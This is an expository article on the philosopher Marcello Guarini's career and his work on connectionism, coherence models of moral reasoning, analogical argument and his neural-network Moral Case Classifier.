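# Marcello Guarini: his career and his work on neural networks, moral reasoning and machine ethics

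## Guarini's career and the questions he works on

Marcello Guarini is a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Ontario, Canada. He works on the philosophy of artificial intelligence, argument by analogy and machine ethics, the study of how machines could make or model moral judgements. His most distinctive papers use small neural networks, computer models that learn from examples, to examine whether good moral judgement depends on principles, a question philosophers usually pursue without computers. The main one is the Moral Case Classifier, a network he trained to label descriptions of acts as permissible or impermissible. He began in the 1990s by defending neural networks as models of thought, turned to ethics in the 2000s, and has recently written about blame, emotion and the moral status of AI systems.

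### Education and career

Guarini took his B.A. at Windsor and his M.A. and Ph.D. at the University of Western Ontario, according to the University of Windsor's *Winter 2015 Undergraduate Calendar*. His doctoral dissertation, *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* (1998), was a study in the philosophy of computational neural modelling. In much of it he replies to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks either carry out the symbol processing that older theories of mind described or cannot model thinking at all. Guarini thought earlier respondents had given too little attention to two notions in that argument, implementation and rule. In his work on ethics, he returns to the question of what it means for a network to follow a rule that nobody wrote into it.

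He joined Windsor's philosophy department in July 2002. It was already a centre of informal logic, the study of arguments as people make them in ordinary language. Two founders of that field, Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, had taught there since the 1960s, and the argumentation theorists Hans Hansen, Christopher Tindale and Douglas Walton also held posts there by 2015. Guarini belongs to Windsor's Centre for Research in Reasoning, Argumentation and Rhetoric, and this setting probably influenced his work on analogy, the second strand of his research.

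His work in that strand won the first essay competition of the Association for Informal Logic and Critical Thinking (AILACT), worth US$500, which AILACT's list of winners dates to 2004. The winning essay was a shorter version of *A Defense of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments* (2004), in which he opposed the philosopher Bruce Waller's proposal to recast arguments by analogy as deductions. Although the published paper is dated 2004, Guarini submitted it in 2005, and the issue came out in January 2006.

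Guarini held a University of Windsor humanities fellowship in 2003–2004 and received an individual grant from Canada's federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC) in 2005, according to the university's *Marcello Guarini, Research Fellow*. He later held a junior research chair in his faculty and a digital humanities fellowship from SHARCNET, a consortium of Ontario universities and colleges that shares high-performance computers. Windsor's student union nominated him for teacher of the year in 2002–2003, his first year in the job, and in 2005 the public broadcaster TVO named him one of Ontario's top thirty lecturers. His courses have ranged from introductory ethics and the theory of knowledge to Kant and the philosophy of punishment.

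By the winter of 2015 Guarini was an associate professor and head of the philosophy department. In July 2016 he began a two-year appointment as acting dean of the University of Windsor's Faculty of Arts, Humanities and Social Sciences (*Acting deans appointed to two faculties*), and he became dean on 1 November 2017 (University of Windsor, 2017). The political scientist Cheryl Collier succeeded him on 1 July 2021 (*Political science professor to take up decanal appointment*). His faculty page, *Dr. Marcello Guarini*, describes him as a former dean whose current research concerns the philosophy of artificial intelligence and agency.

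### Collaborators and editorial work

Guarini has written most of his papers alone. He and the cognitive scientist Paul Bello wrote a 2012 chapter on the difficulties of moving military robots from places without civilians to places where civilians live. Guarini, Amy Butchart, Paul Simard Smith and Andrei Moldovan compiled a 115-page guide to research on analogy, published in *Informal Logic* in 2009. The guide is unusually broad, covering work from mathematics, engineering, theology, cognitive science and several legal traditions, including *qiyas*, the use of analogy in Islamic law.

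He also wrote the introduction to a 2013 issue of the philosophy journal *Topoi* on machine ethics and contributed a paper to it. In the opening paper, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox argued that people should treat the intelligent machines they discussed as neither moral agents (beings that can act rightly or wrongly) nor moral patients (beings to whom others owe moral consideration). Thomas Powers, in the same issue, raised the possibility that some computers might be agents without being patients. Guarini himself addressed the moral status of machines years later. Bello and Selmer Bringsjord also wrote a paper for the issue, on how people decide who or what caused an outcome. Guarini has also sat on the advisory board of a Springer book series in applied philosophy.

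### Main publications

The University of Windsor's two lists of his work, together with a conference paper from 2003, supply the titles in this table.

| Year | Title | Where it appeared | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | *A Defense of Connectionism Against the "Syntactic" Argument* | *Synthese* | Neural networks and mind |
| 2003 | *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning* | Ontario Society for the Study of Argumentation conference | Neural networks and ethics |
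| 2004 | *A Defense of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments* | *Informal Logic* | Analogy |
| 2006 | *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* | *IEEE Intelligent Systems* | Neural networks and moral principles |
| 2007 | *Computation, Coherence, and Ethical Reasoning* | *Minds and Machines* | Coherence in ethics |
| 2009 | *Computational Theories of Mind, and Fodor's Analysis of Neural Network Behaviour* | The artificial intelligence journal *JETAI* | Neural networks and mind |
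| 2009 | *Resources for Research on Analogy* (with Butchart, Simard Smith and Moldovan) | *Informal Logic* | Analogy |
| 2010 | *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* | *Minds and Machines* | Moral principles and analogy |
| 2011 | *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* | *Machine Ethics* (Cambridge) | Machine ethics |
| 2012 | *Robotic Warfare* (with Bello) | *Robot Ethics* (MIT Press) | Military robots |
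| 2012 | *Conative Dimensions of Machine Ethics* | *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* | Duty and motivation |
| 2016 | *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* | *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (Springer) | Moral cognition |
| 2026 | *Reflections on the Scope of Totally Grounded Analogies* | *Journal of the IGPL* | Analogy |
| 2026 | *Ongoing Inquiry into Analogical Arguments* | *Routledge Handbook of Argumentation Theory* | Analogy |
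| 2026 | *When Machines Make Humans Feel* | *Journal of Superintelligence* | Emotion and AI |
| 2026, forthcoming | *Blame, Responsibility, and Agency* | *American Philosophical Quarterly* | Moral status of AI |

*Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning* (Guarini, 2003) applied neural networks to moral argument only ten months after he arrived at Windsor. He also kept working on his earlier subject, and was still replying to Fodor in 2009. James Garson and Cameron Buckner cite his *A defence of connectionism against the "syntactic" argument* in their *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on connectionism. He wrote about analogy throughout this period, and a 2010 paper addresses both analogy and the dispute over moral principles. The university's list of his work has no titles from 2016, when he was appointed acting dean, to 2026, but the list is only a selection, so the gap may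 be smaller than it looks.

### Neural networks and connectionism

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation value, often a number between 0 and 1, and each connection has a weight, which is positive if activity in one unit raises activity in the next and negative if it lowers it. To work out a unit's activation *a*, the program multiplies each incoming activation *x* by the weight *w* of its connection, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and puts the total through a function *f* that squeezes it into the permitted range:

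*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

If a unit has two inputs, both 1, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0, the total is 1. A common choice of *f*, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z), where *z* is the total, turns that into an activation of about 0.73. In a typical network, input units hold a description of the case, output units hold the answer, and hidden units between them carry activity from one to the other.

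The weights usually start at random values, so the network's first answers are useless. During training, the program gives the network an example whose right answer is known, compares the network's output with that answer, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the right answer in the case above were 1, the program would raise both weights slightly. After many passes through the examples, the network answers most of them correctly and, if training has gone well, most new cases too. The programmer chooses the examples and the training procedure but doesn't write a rule for telling one kind of case from another. What the network learns is spread across its weights, often in a form that is hard to put into words. Today's chatbots work on the same principle at a much larger scale.

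Connectionism is the view that networks of this sort are the best models of human thinking. The rival classical theory is that thoughts are structured like sentences, and that the mind moves between them by operations sensitive to that structure, much as a digital computer does. *Connectionism, Classical Cognitivism and Reduction* (1991), a dissertation from the University of Wisconsin, sets out the contrast in these terms. On the classical account, someone who believes that Anna is tall and Ben is short can conclude that Anna is tall because the first belief contains the second as a part. A connectionist has to explain the same inference by activity spreading through weighted connections, perhaps with no such part in the system. Both sides accept that networks can compute useful things, but they disagree about whether networks explain thought or only show how a brain might run the symbolic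 processes that explain it.

### Machine ethics and its two motives

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Machine Ethics* (2011), define machine ethics as developing ethics for machines, as opposed to ethics for the people who use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* similarly distinguishes problems about AI systems as tools, such as privacy, bias and manipulation, from machine ethics, which treats the systems themselves as the subjects of ethics. The field was young when Guarini entered it. Peter Danielson's *Artificial Morality*, arguably the first book-length attempt to model moral reasoning by computer, appeared in 1992, and a 2002 workshop in Baden-Baden began to bring interested researchers together. In 2005 the Andersons organised the first symposium on machine ethics held by the Association for the Advancement of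 Artificial Intelligence. Guarini published his first paper on classifying moral cases in 2006.

Guarini sorts work in the field by its motive. Researchers with a practical motive want to build a machine for some use, such as a care robot or a weapons system that respects ethical limits. Those with a reflexive motive build machines, or think about how to build them, to understand ethics itself. One person can have both motives. He prefers these labels to the more common "engineering" and "philosophical" sides because an engineer who wants an ethically constrained robot must first decide which constraints are appropriate, and a philosopher who tries to specify moral reasoning in enough detail for a computer must learn something about computation and psychology.

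His own experiments with networks belong on the reflexive side, since they are meant to find out what a system can learn without explicit principles and how it goes wrong. A network that misclassifies one killing in ten may therefore still be philosophically instructive, though it would be a disaster in a weapon. However, a result about a small artificial network bears on human ethics only if there is some reason to think that the network and human moral reasoning are alike in the relevant way.

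Susan Anderson places the question of whether anyone should build highly intelligent machines in machine metaethics, not in machine ethics proper. Guarini's recent writing on AI and emotion is closer to that question than to his earlier experiments.

### Particularists and generalists

Moral generalists hold that moral judgement depends on principles of some kind. Moral particularists, of whom the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the most prominent, hold that sound judgement can do without them. The strictest sort of principle is a total standard, a rule without exceptions that yields a verdict once the facts are known, such as "lying is always wrong". Counterexamples to such rules are easy to find. Most people, for instance, think it right to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. A generalist can instead adopt a contributory standard, on which a feature counts for or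 against an act but does not settle the verdict alone. Lying then always counts against an act, but the victim's life counts for more.

Dancy also attacks the weaker principles. He defends holism about reasons, the claim that whether a feature counts for or against an act depends on what else is true of the case. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if you stole the book from a library, then on Dancy's view I have no reason at all to return it to you, rather than a weak reason that the library's claim outweighs. The generalist may answer that the principle was badly worded, and that what counts is having borrowed something from a person entitled to lend it. The particularist replies that there will be exceptions to the new wording too, and that no one has shown that the revisions would ever end. Even if they did, the finished principle might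 be far too long for anyone to reason with.

A neural network can learn to sort cases without being given a principle, but it can still conform to one that nobody has stated. Its success therefore supports particularism less than it first seems to. People who judge well may also need stated principles to explain their verdicts or change their minds. Guarini built and trained a neural network, the Moral Case Classifier, to explore these possibilities.

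## Neural networks, coherence and analogy in reasoning

### Rules that nobody wrote

Guarini first published an argument about unwritten rules in 2001. The philosophers Terry Horgan and John Tienson had proposed that the mind processes sentence-like representations without following strict rules about them. For example, someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator will generally go to the refrigerator. She might be stopped by a stroke, or by something psychological, such as interest in a conversation, a decision to diet or the suspicion that there is a bomb behind the door. Traditional cognitive scientists hope to write the psychological exceptions into a fuller rule, which would then fail only when the body broke down or something outside interfered. Horgan and Tienson think the list of psychological exceptions is endless, much as particularists think the exceptions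 to moral principles are. They hoped that neural networks would show how a mind without strict rules could work.

They foresaw an objection, the "syntactic" argument, which Aizawa (1994), in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, worked out in full:

1. Every unit in a network computes its activation by an exact rule.
2. If a network represents anything, exact rules pair its patterns of activation with what they represent.
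3. Together, these rules fix which representation follows which.
4. A network therefore obeys strict rules about its representations, with exceptions only when it breaks down or something outside interferes.

Aizawa's example is a simple animal whose brain has two input units and two output units. If both inputs are 0, both outputs are 0, and any other input turns both outputs on. The input 00 stands for no dog, 01 for a dog on the right, 10 for a dog on the left and 11 for dogs on both sides, while the output 11 stands for fleeing. The animal then conforms to rules such as "if there is a dog on the left, flee". If a modeller instead reads both 00 and 01 as "no dog", the rule becomes "if there is no dog, flee or do not flee". Aizawa still counts this rule as strict, because one or the other always happens.

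Horgan and Tienson answered that two networks might both turn input A into C and input B into D, yet respond differently to A and B together because their training began from different weights. Aizawa replied that there is still a fact about what each network does. Guarini disputes the last step of the argument. He draws on the practice of cognitive modelling and on considerations of function to reject Aizawa's account of how a network uses rules about its representations.

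This is the right step to attack, because Aizawa distinguishes a rule that describes a device from a rule that belongs to the mechanism driving it. Anyone can tabulate what a finite device does with each input, but the table doesn't show that the device works by consulting anything like it. The rule "flee or do not flee" is an especially poor candidate for part of the mechanism, since it omits whatever decides between the two. Aizawa does have a good reply, which is that if his rules don't govern the network, Horgan and Tienson must explain how their looser ones do. This reply is weaker against someone who denies that the network uses either kind of rule.

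### Fodor on changing one belief

Guarini's second defence of networks, *Computational theories of mind, and Fodor's analysis of neural network behaviour* (2009), concerns the revision of beliefs. Fodor thought this hard for any computer model, because a new belief may bear on any of the old ones, but he thought networks were worse off than classical systems. His case against them, as Fortney (2010) summarises it, comes to this:

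1. In a neural network each belief is a single node, and its meaning depends on the network around it.
2. To add a belief, one must therefore add a node.
3. A new node changes the meaning of every other node.
4. A network therefore cannot take on one new belief and leave the others as they were.

Guarini rejects the first premise because it is true only of what he calls ultralocal networks, in which each node stands for a proposition. In many other networks, a proposition is a pattern of activity across many units, and a single unit need not stand for anything. A modeller can add a unit to such a network without altering every representation in it. Guarini's example is a small network for judging acts, whose "theory" of right and wrong lies in its weights. Retraining it on one disputed act may shift every weight, but if the verdicts on all the other acts stay the same, the theory has changed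 in only one respect.

Fodor also supposed that connectionists want to model all of a person's beliefs at once. Guarini replies that their networks cover limited domains, and that many such networks, perhaps alongside a classical, language-like system, might together serve in place of a total theory. He admits he has not shown that networks can revise beliefs on a large scale, but the example does refute the claim that they cannot do so in principle. The appeal to limited domains is weaker, because something must still work out which domains a new fact affects, and that was Fodor's original problem.

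### Thagard's model of coherence

The philosopher Paul Thagard builds networks of the kind Fodor described, with one unit for each claim. The modeller sets the links by hand rather than training the network, then runs it until it settles on a set of accepted claims.

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, define the task as dividing a finite set of elements, such as propositions or goals, into accepted and rejected ones. Weighted constraints link pairs of elements. A positive constraint links elements that fit together, such as a hypothesis and the evidence it explains, and is satisfied when both are accepted or both are rejected. A negative constraint links elements that conflict, and is satisfied when one is accepted and the other rejected. A division's coherence is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies, and the best division has the highest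 total.

Suppose that one hypothesis explains three pieces of evidence and a rival explains only one of them. Each explanatory link has a weight of 1, the conflict between the hypotheses has a weight of 3, and all the evidence is accepted. Accepting only the first hypothesis gives the highest score, 3 + 3 = 6. Accepting only the rival scores 1 + 3 = 4, and accepting both scores 3 + 1 = 4 because it leaves the conflict unsatisfied.

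For larger problems this kind of counting is hopeless. With 100 propositions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible divisions, about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that almost certainly no efficient method solves every case exactly. A neural network can look for a good approximate answer. In Thagard's program ECHO, positive constraints become excitatory links and negative constraints inhibitory ones, and each unit's activation *a* lies between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). At each step a unit's net input *n* is the weighted sum of its neighbours' activations, and the program updates every unit at once:

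*a*(*t* + 1) = *a*(*t*)(1 − *θ*) + *n*(max − *a*(*t*)), if *n* > 0

*a*(*t* + 1) = *a*(*t*)(1 − *θ*) + *n*(*a*(*t*) − min), otherwise

Here *θ* is a decay rate, max is 1 and min is −1. For a unit with activation 0.2, decay 0.05 and net input 0.3, the new value is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.43. With a net input of −0.3, the new value would be 0.2 × 0.95 − 0.3 × 1.2 = −0.17, and the unit would go from weak acceptance to weak rejection. The program repeats this step until the values stop changing, which may not happen.

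Evidence needs special treatment, because accepting every rejected element and rejecting every accepted one would satisfy exactly the same constraints. ECHO links each piece of evidence to an extra unit that is always active. This gives the evidence priority, although the network may still reject some of it. Thagard ran ECHO on historical disputes such as Ptolemy against Copernicus and phlogiston against oxygen. With the same parameter values each time, it settled on the theory that we now think is correct.

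In ethics Thagard combines four kinds of coherence. Explanatory coherence fits hypotheses to evidence, such as evidence on whether executions deter murder. Deductive coherence fits principles to particular judgements, deliberative coherence fits actions to goals, and analogical coherence fits the judgement of one case to the judgement of another. His example is an opponent of capital punishment who yet feels that Paul Bernardo, a Canadian convicted of torturing and murdering two young women, deserves to die. Thagard means the model to describe how people reason at their best, and so also to correct bad reasoning. He claims that it overcomes two old problems with building ethics on foundations: nobody has found foundations that most people accept, and the proposed ones are too limited to support much.

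### Guarini's objections and Bailey's replies

Guarini called his 2003 criticism friendly, but he thought Thagard's claim premature at best. A network can be tested against past scientific disputes because historians of science largely agree on which theories should have won, but there is no such agreement about moral disputes. Even if there were, it would not determine the weights. In the example above, a conflict weight of 1.5 gives the same winner as a weight of 3. But if the rival explained two of the three pieces of evidence, accepting the first hypothesis alone would still win with a weight of 3, by 6 to 5, while accepting both would win with a weight of 1.5, by 5 to 4.5. Two people whose networks gave the same results for every past case could therefore get different results for the next one.

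It is also unsettled how much weight each of the four kinds of coherence should get. A strict Kantian may give none to empirical considerations, and the utilitarian R. M. Hare would have given little or none to analogies, which usually rest on intuitions he refused to assume. Thagard had anticipated some of this. He admitted that he had no algorithm for setting the weights and only hoped that discussion would produce a common set. He also pointed out that extreme Kantian and utilitarian views clash with most people's judgements, but Guarini answers that this shows at most that both sorts of consideration deserve some weight.

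Andrew Bailey, who commented on the paper at the conference, thought that Guarini had treated two separate problems as one. The first, according to Bailey (2003) in *Commentary on Guarini*, is that many networks fit any finite set of solved cases. This is as true in science as in ethics, so moral disagreement is not the cause. The second problem is peculiar to ethics. Before the network can run, the modeller must decide how much consequences should count against principles, which is already a moral judgement. This sharpens Guarini's case, because the model takes in contested moral assumptions at the start.

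Guarini also objects that Thagard's model lets redundant principles add to a verdict's coherence. Suppose that an act is right only if it maximises happiness, and that Jack broke a promise when doing so did not maximise happiness. It follows that Jack acted wrongly. Narrower principles follow from the general one, such as that breaking a promise is right only if it maximises happiness, and each gives the verdict another positive link. The verdict then gains coherence in the model, although its support was already as strong as possible. Guarini compares a shirt that contains both red and blue. Each colour entails that the shirt is coloured, and having both doesn't make that conclusion better supported. (One of his narrower principles, about keeping promises, doesn't entail anything about a broken one, but others would serve.) Someone might reply that moral principles always carry an unstated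 "other things being equal", but Guarini answers that they would then entail no verdicts, and the model would lose its deductive part.

Bailey finds this uncharitable, because Thagard's measure compares ways of dividing one given set of elements and doesn't imply that a larger set is more coherent than a smaller one. Bailey is right about the definition, but the objection still holds in another form. Suppose a principle supports a verdict with a weight of 1, a firm opposing judgement conflicts with the verdict with a weight of 1.5, and both the principle and the judgement are held accepted. The network rejects the verdict. If the modeller replaces the principle with two narrower ones, each with a weight of 1, the network accepts the verdict by 2 to 1.5. The outcome therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides the principle.

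Guarini considered his last objection the most important. To argue that one set of beliefs is better than another because it is more coherent, a person needs some reason to think it is more coherent, and nobody can work that out in their head for more than a few beliefs. A computer could do the calculation, but Thagard wants to capture what good reasoners have always done, including before computers existed. Even if some network in the brain settles on the most coherent set, the person still could not offer that fact to anyone as a reason.

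Bailey thinks the objection has considerable force but assumes internalism, roughly the view that people are justified only if they can tell that they are. Thagard could say that someone who reasons well is justified whether or not she can tell. He also stresses that moral deliberation is social and proceeds piece by piece. When Guarini returned to the argument in 2007, he confined it to reflective justification, the kind that a person can state and defend, and left open whether a coherence engine might guide an android with the abilities of a five-year-old. The objection holds when limited in this way. Bailey's reply may show that Thagard's reasoner has justified beliefs, but it does not help her defend them to an opponent.

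In 2003 Guarini thought a significantly different model was more promising than a repaired version of Thagard's, but he did not offer one. He went further in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), where he accepted local coherence but still rejected global coherence. Someone who grants that two cases are morally alike but judges them differently, and can point to no relevant difference, is being incoherent even though she has not contradicted herself. She can see the incoherence without examining the rest of her beliefs. Arguments by analogy often work by exposing such incoherence.

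### Analogy without a hidden rule

Many philosophers think that an argument by analogy depends on an unstated rule. Bruce Waller reconstructs such arguments in ethics and law as follows: we agree about one case; the best reason for our view of it is some principle; the principle also covers a second case; so consistency requires us to judge the second case by that principle too. In *A Defence of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments* (2004), Guarini raises several difficulties for this proposal.

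Waller says that a good analogy reminds us of a principle we share. Guarini imagines a man, Jack, who rejects the principle that nobody is obliged to sustain a life made dependent on them by force. Judith Thomson's story of the violinist then persuades him that abortion after rape is permissible, and he comes to accept the principle too. The analogy cannot have reminded him of something he had just denied. Nor do his earlier judgements suggest that he held the principle unconsciously. Linguists have evidence that speakers hold unconscious rules of grammar because speakers' judgements about sentences fit those rules, but Jack's judgements went against the principle. Even if he did hold it unconsciously, a claim he would sincerely disown cannot be a premise in the argument that persuaded him. Guarini reports that some of his students changed their minds in this way, while others accepted the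 conclusion without endorsing any principle. This is informal evidence, but it is enough to show that Jack is not far-fetched.

In a legal example from Kimberlé Crenshaw, a group of black women sued General Motors for discrimination. The company had hired white women and black men, and the court dismissed the case because the law listed race and sex as separate grounds but not the two combined. White men who sue for reverse discrimination also combine race and sex, but Crenshaw found that no court had dismissed their cases for that reason. She concluded that the courts should treat both kinds of case alike. Readers can accept her argument whether they think both should go ahead or neither should. Waller's form requires agreement on the first case and on a principle that decides it, and here there is neither.

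Guarini puts most weight on the fact that analogies can be stronger or weaker. He developed this point in *Two-wise and Three-wise Similarity, and Non-deductive Analogical Arguments* (2016), this time also against the legal theorist Scott Brewer, who thinks that a reasoner first infers a rule from the earlier cases and then applies it by deduction. Suppose that a prosecutor and a defence lawyer cite equally many precedents of equal authority. Each infers a rule from them, and each rule yields a verdict. If the prosecutor's precedents differ from the present case in several weighty respects and the defence's do not, the defence has the better argument. On the deductive reconstruction the two look equally good, because once the rule is in place the differences no longer count. Guarini's own version has no such rule:

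1. Case *a* has certain features.
2. Case *b* has the same features.
3. So we should treat *a* and *b* alike in a particular respect.

The premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and an opponent can weaken the argument by pointing out a relevant difference.

A deductivist can fairly reply that a weighty difference between the precedent and the new case may show that the inferred rule was too broad, and so make the rule less credible. The strength of the analogy would then depend on how well the rule is supported. Guarini grants that premises can vary in strength but denies only that this explains all the variation. In 2016 he left reformulated deductive versions for later work. His argument from degrees is therefore less decisive than the examples of Jack and Crenshaw, which don't depend on it.

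On Guarini's account, an arguer who moves from one case to the next without a rule still names the features the cases share, and others can dispute whether those features matter. This partly answers the worry that the step is an unexplained flash of insight. However, he has no formula for weighing similarities against differences, and in 2004 he said that how people judge similarity needed more study. He had faulted Thagard for a similar gap. The gap is less serious for Guarini's account, because he never claimed that his method would bring people to agree, and the weighing is done openly, so each side can challenge it.

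Guarini's account of analogy draws heavily on the work of the philosopher Trudy Govier, but he draws the main division differently. He separates classificatory analogies, which support treating cases alike, from predictive ones, such as an inference from the health of rats to that of humans. Govier suggested that only the first kind can use imaginary cases, but Guarini points out that physicists successfully predict the behaviour of real gases from an ideal gas, which doesn't exist.

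The dispute has continued. Fábio Perin Shecaira defended Waller's form in 2013, and Bermejo-Luque (2014) objected that his standard would condemn many good analogical arguments. Liao (2024), in *The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments*, argues that one can drop the claim of similarity and reduce an analogy to another kind of argument.

In *Reflections on the Scope of Totally Grounded Analogies* (2026), Guarini considers analogies that guarantee their conclusions. An analogy is totally grounded if the features the two cases share are enough to give both of them the further property in question. If one tile is square because it has four equal straight sides and four right angles, another tile with those features is also square, whatever its colour or size. Most moral comparisons don't offer this guarantee. One broken promise may be wrong because it hurt a friend, while another that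 hurt a friend just as much may be justified because it was the only way to save a life. Guarini argues that partially grounded analogies, which can have true premises and a false conclusion, are probably more common. If he is right, the non-deductive account of 2004 fits most of the analogies people use, and the deductive account fits a smaller group in which no further difference between the cases could matter.

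## The Moral Case Classifier and the dispute over moral principles

### Learning without rules

People learn right and wrong from a limited number of cases and then judge new ones. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith questioned whether a particularist could explain this, since a learner seems to have nothing to carry over to a new case except some general pattern. Jonathan Dancy suggested in 1999 that neural networks might provide the explanation, since nobody has to write a moral rule into them.

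Guarini began testing the suggestion in 2005. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes his 2006 study, in which he trained a network on 22 short cases and tested it on 38 more. For example, it is permissible for Jack to kill Jill if innocent lives are saved, but not if he makes a lot of money. The network classified the new cases fairly well, but it could pick up a bias for or against one sex unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in the training cases. The killer's name is morally irrelevant, so a network can do well on a test even if it has learned to rely on features that have no bearing on whether an act is permissible.

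Guarini also looked at how people revise their moral verdicts. One method is to compare cases that differ in a single respect. Suppose someone judges that Jack may kill Jill to save many innocent people, but that Jill may not kill Jack for the same purpose. Only the names differ, so unless that person thinks names matter, one of the verdicts should change. The 2006 network could not revise its verdicts in this way. It gave a verdict on each case but no reasons, and Guarini thought a more developed artificial moral agent would have to give them.

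Guarini concluded that contributory standards are central to reclassification, because asking whether a difference between two cases matters means asking what the differing feature contributes. In *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), Howard and Muntean think that the study makes particularism look stronger than it first seems, because the network needed no exceptionless principles, but that its conclusion still goes somewhat against particularism. That is a fair reading, though Dancy had offered networks only as a model of learning, and the network did learn successfully.

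### How the network works

The network in Guarini's later papers has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and 1 output unit. Every case is about Jack and Jill. It begins by stating who acts, whether that person kills or allows a death, and who dies. One or more phrases from a list of six motives and eight consequences usually follow. Each phrase has its own pattern of numbers across the input units.

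The program presents one phrase at a time. After each phrase it copies the hidden units' activations to the context units, which pass them back to the hidden units along with the next phrase. If *x*(*t*) is the phrase at step *t* and *h*(*t*) is the resulting set of hidden activations, then:

*h*(*t*) = *f*(*W* *x*(*t*) + *U* *h*(*t* − 1) + *b*)

Here *W* holds the weights from the input units and *U* those from the context units, while *b* and *f* have the same meanings as in the formula for a single unit. The context units act as a short-term memory, so after the last phrase the hidden units represent the whole case. The output should be 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. For example, if Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent people survive as a result, the target is 1. If Jack lets Jill die out of revenge, the target is −1.

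Guarini compared two ways of training the network. In straight training, the target stays at 0 until the network has received the whole case. In subcase training, the network also gets targets as the case builds up, so a killing might count as impermissible until the phrase "in self-defence" is added, and as permissible after that. Subcase training was faster whenever both methods worked, and it succeeded with some networks that straight training could not train. This is to be expected, because subcase training corrects the network several times per case. It also teaches the network how each added phrase changes the verdict, which matters for the conclusions Guarini drew.

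### Thomson's violinist in state space

In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Some of the cases are modeled on an argument by Judith Thomson. In her example, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson argues that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may end a pregnancy that results from rape, since in both cases someone has used force to make one life dependent on another. An opponent may answer that disconnecting yourself only lets the violinist die, whereas abortion kills the fetus.

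Guarini gave the network the opponent's verdicts, which were that letting someone die was permissible if it brought freedom from an imposed burden, but killing someone for the same freedom was not. The trained network gave the intended verdict on all 4 training cases and all 33 test cases of each sort.

Some people who start with these verdicts find the two situations so alike that they change their minds. Guarini wanted to know how cases can seem alike to someone who judges them differently. His answer uses the network's state space, where the 24 hidden activations for a case fix a point in 24 dimensions and cases with similar activations lie close together. He calculated the principal components, which are the directions along which the points vary most. He then drew each case as a coloured cone whose position, size, tilt and colours showed 14 of these components. Along the first component,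 permissible and impermissible cases fell on opposite sides of zero.

The network received no information about which cases were similar. Guarini compares it with children, who recognise similar cases although adults seldom teach them the similarities in detail. A network with one output unit can only tell the two sorts of case apart if its hidden units have already put them on opposite sides of a boundary, so the neat division is less informative than the arrangement of cases within each side.

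To measure how close a case lies to a group, Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely the group is spread. In one dimension it is the distance from the group's mean divided by the group's standard deviation. A point 3 units from the centres of two clusters is 1 standard deviation from a cluster whose spread is 3, but 3 standard deviations from a cluster whose spread is 1. It therefore counts as closer to the wider cluster. In many dimensions the formula is:

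*D* = √((*x* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*))

Here *x* is the case, *m* is the group's mean and *S* is the group's covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

In his 2013 chapter on coherence, Guarini describes a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. Jack stands for the foetus. The network classified this killing as impermissible, yet by Mahalanobis distance the case lay nearer the permissible cases than the impermissible ones. Guarini treats this as a crude picture of someone who condemns abortion after rape but is open to Thomson's argument. Such a person may sense that the case resembles ones they permit, without knowing why, and then find it incoherent to treat them differently.

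The result may not hold for killings to escape a burden that lack this case's extra features. Guarini explains the case's position partly by those features, since many of the training cases that involved escape from confinement to bed or from loss of privacy were permissible. Mahalanobis distance also favours whichever group is more spread out, so the case may seem close to the permissible group partly because that group is varied. Guarini is not committed to the measure, and he knew of no research on which measure matches people's judgements of moral similarity.

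The network can also use only the features included in its descriptions. Rape and enslavement both violate a person's autonomy, but a network whose inputs have never included autonomy cannot group them on that basis. A person who learns the concept may suddenly see the similarity, whereas the network would need retraining. Guarini suggests that a separate system could extract such features and pass them on, but he admits this is only a sketch.

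### Weighing features or judging wholes

Guarini argues that contributory standards describe the network better than a strong form of holism does. He tested the features separately. The network classified "Jill kills Jack" alone as impermissible. He then replaced the verb with a pattern new to the network, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained freedom from a burden. The network classified this case as permissible. Killing thus seems to count against an act and freedom from a burden seems to count in its favour, but killing outweighs freedom when both are present.

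A holist could reply that killing to escape a burden counts against the act as an indivisible whole, whatever its parts do in other cases. Guarini answers that, in general, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end of the first component, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way. If the combination worked only as a whole, it would be a mystery why adding one part usually shifts a case in the same direction. The number of examples doesn't explain the pattern either, because there were as many permissible burden cases as impermissible ones.

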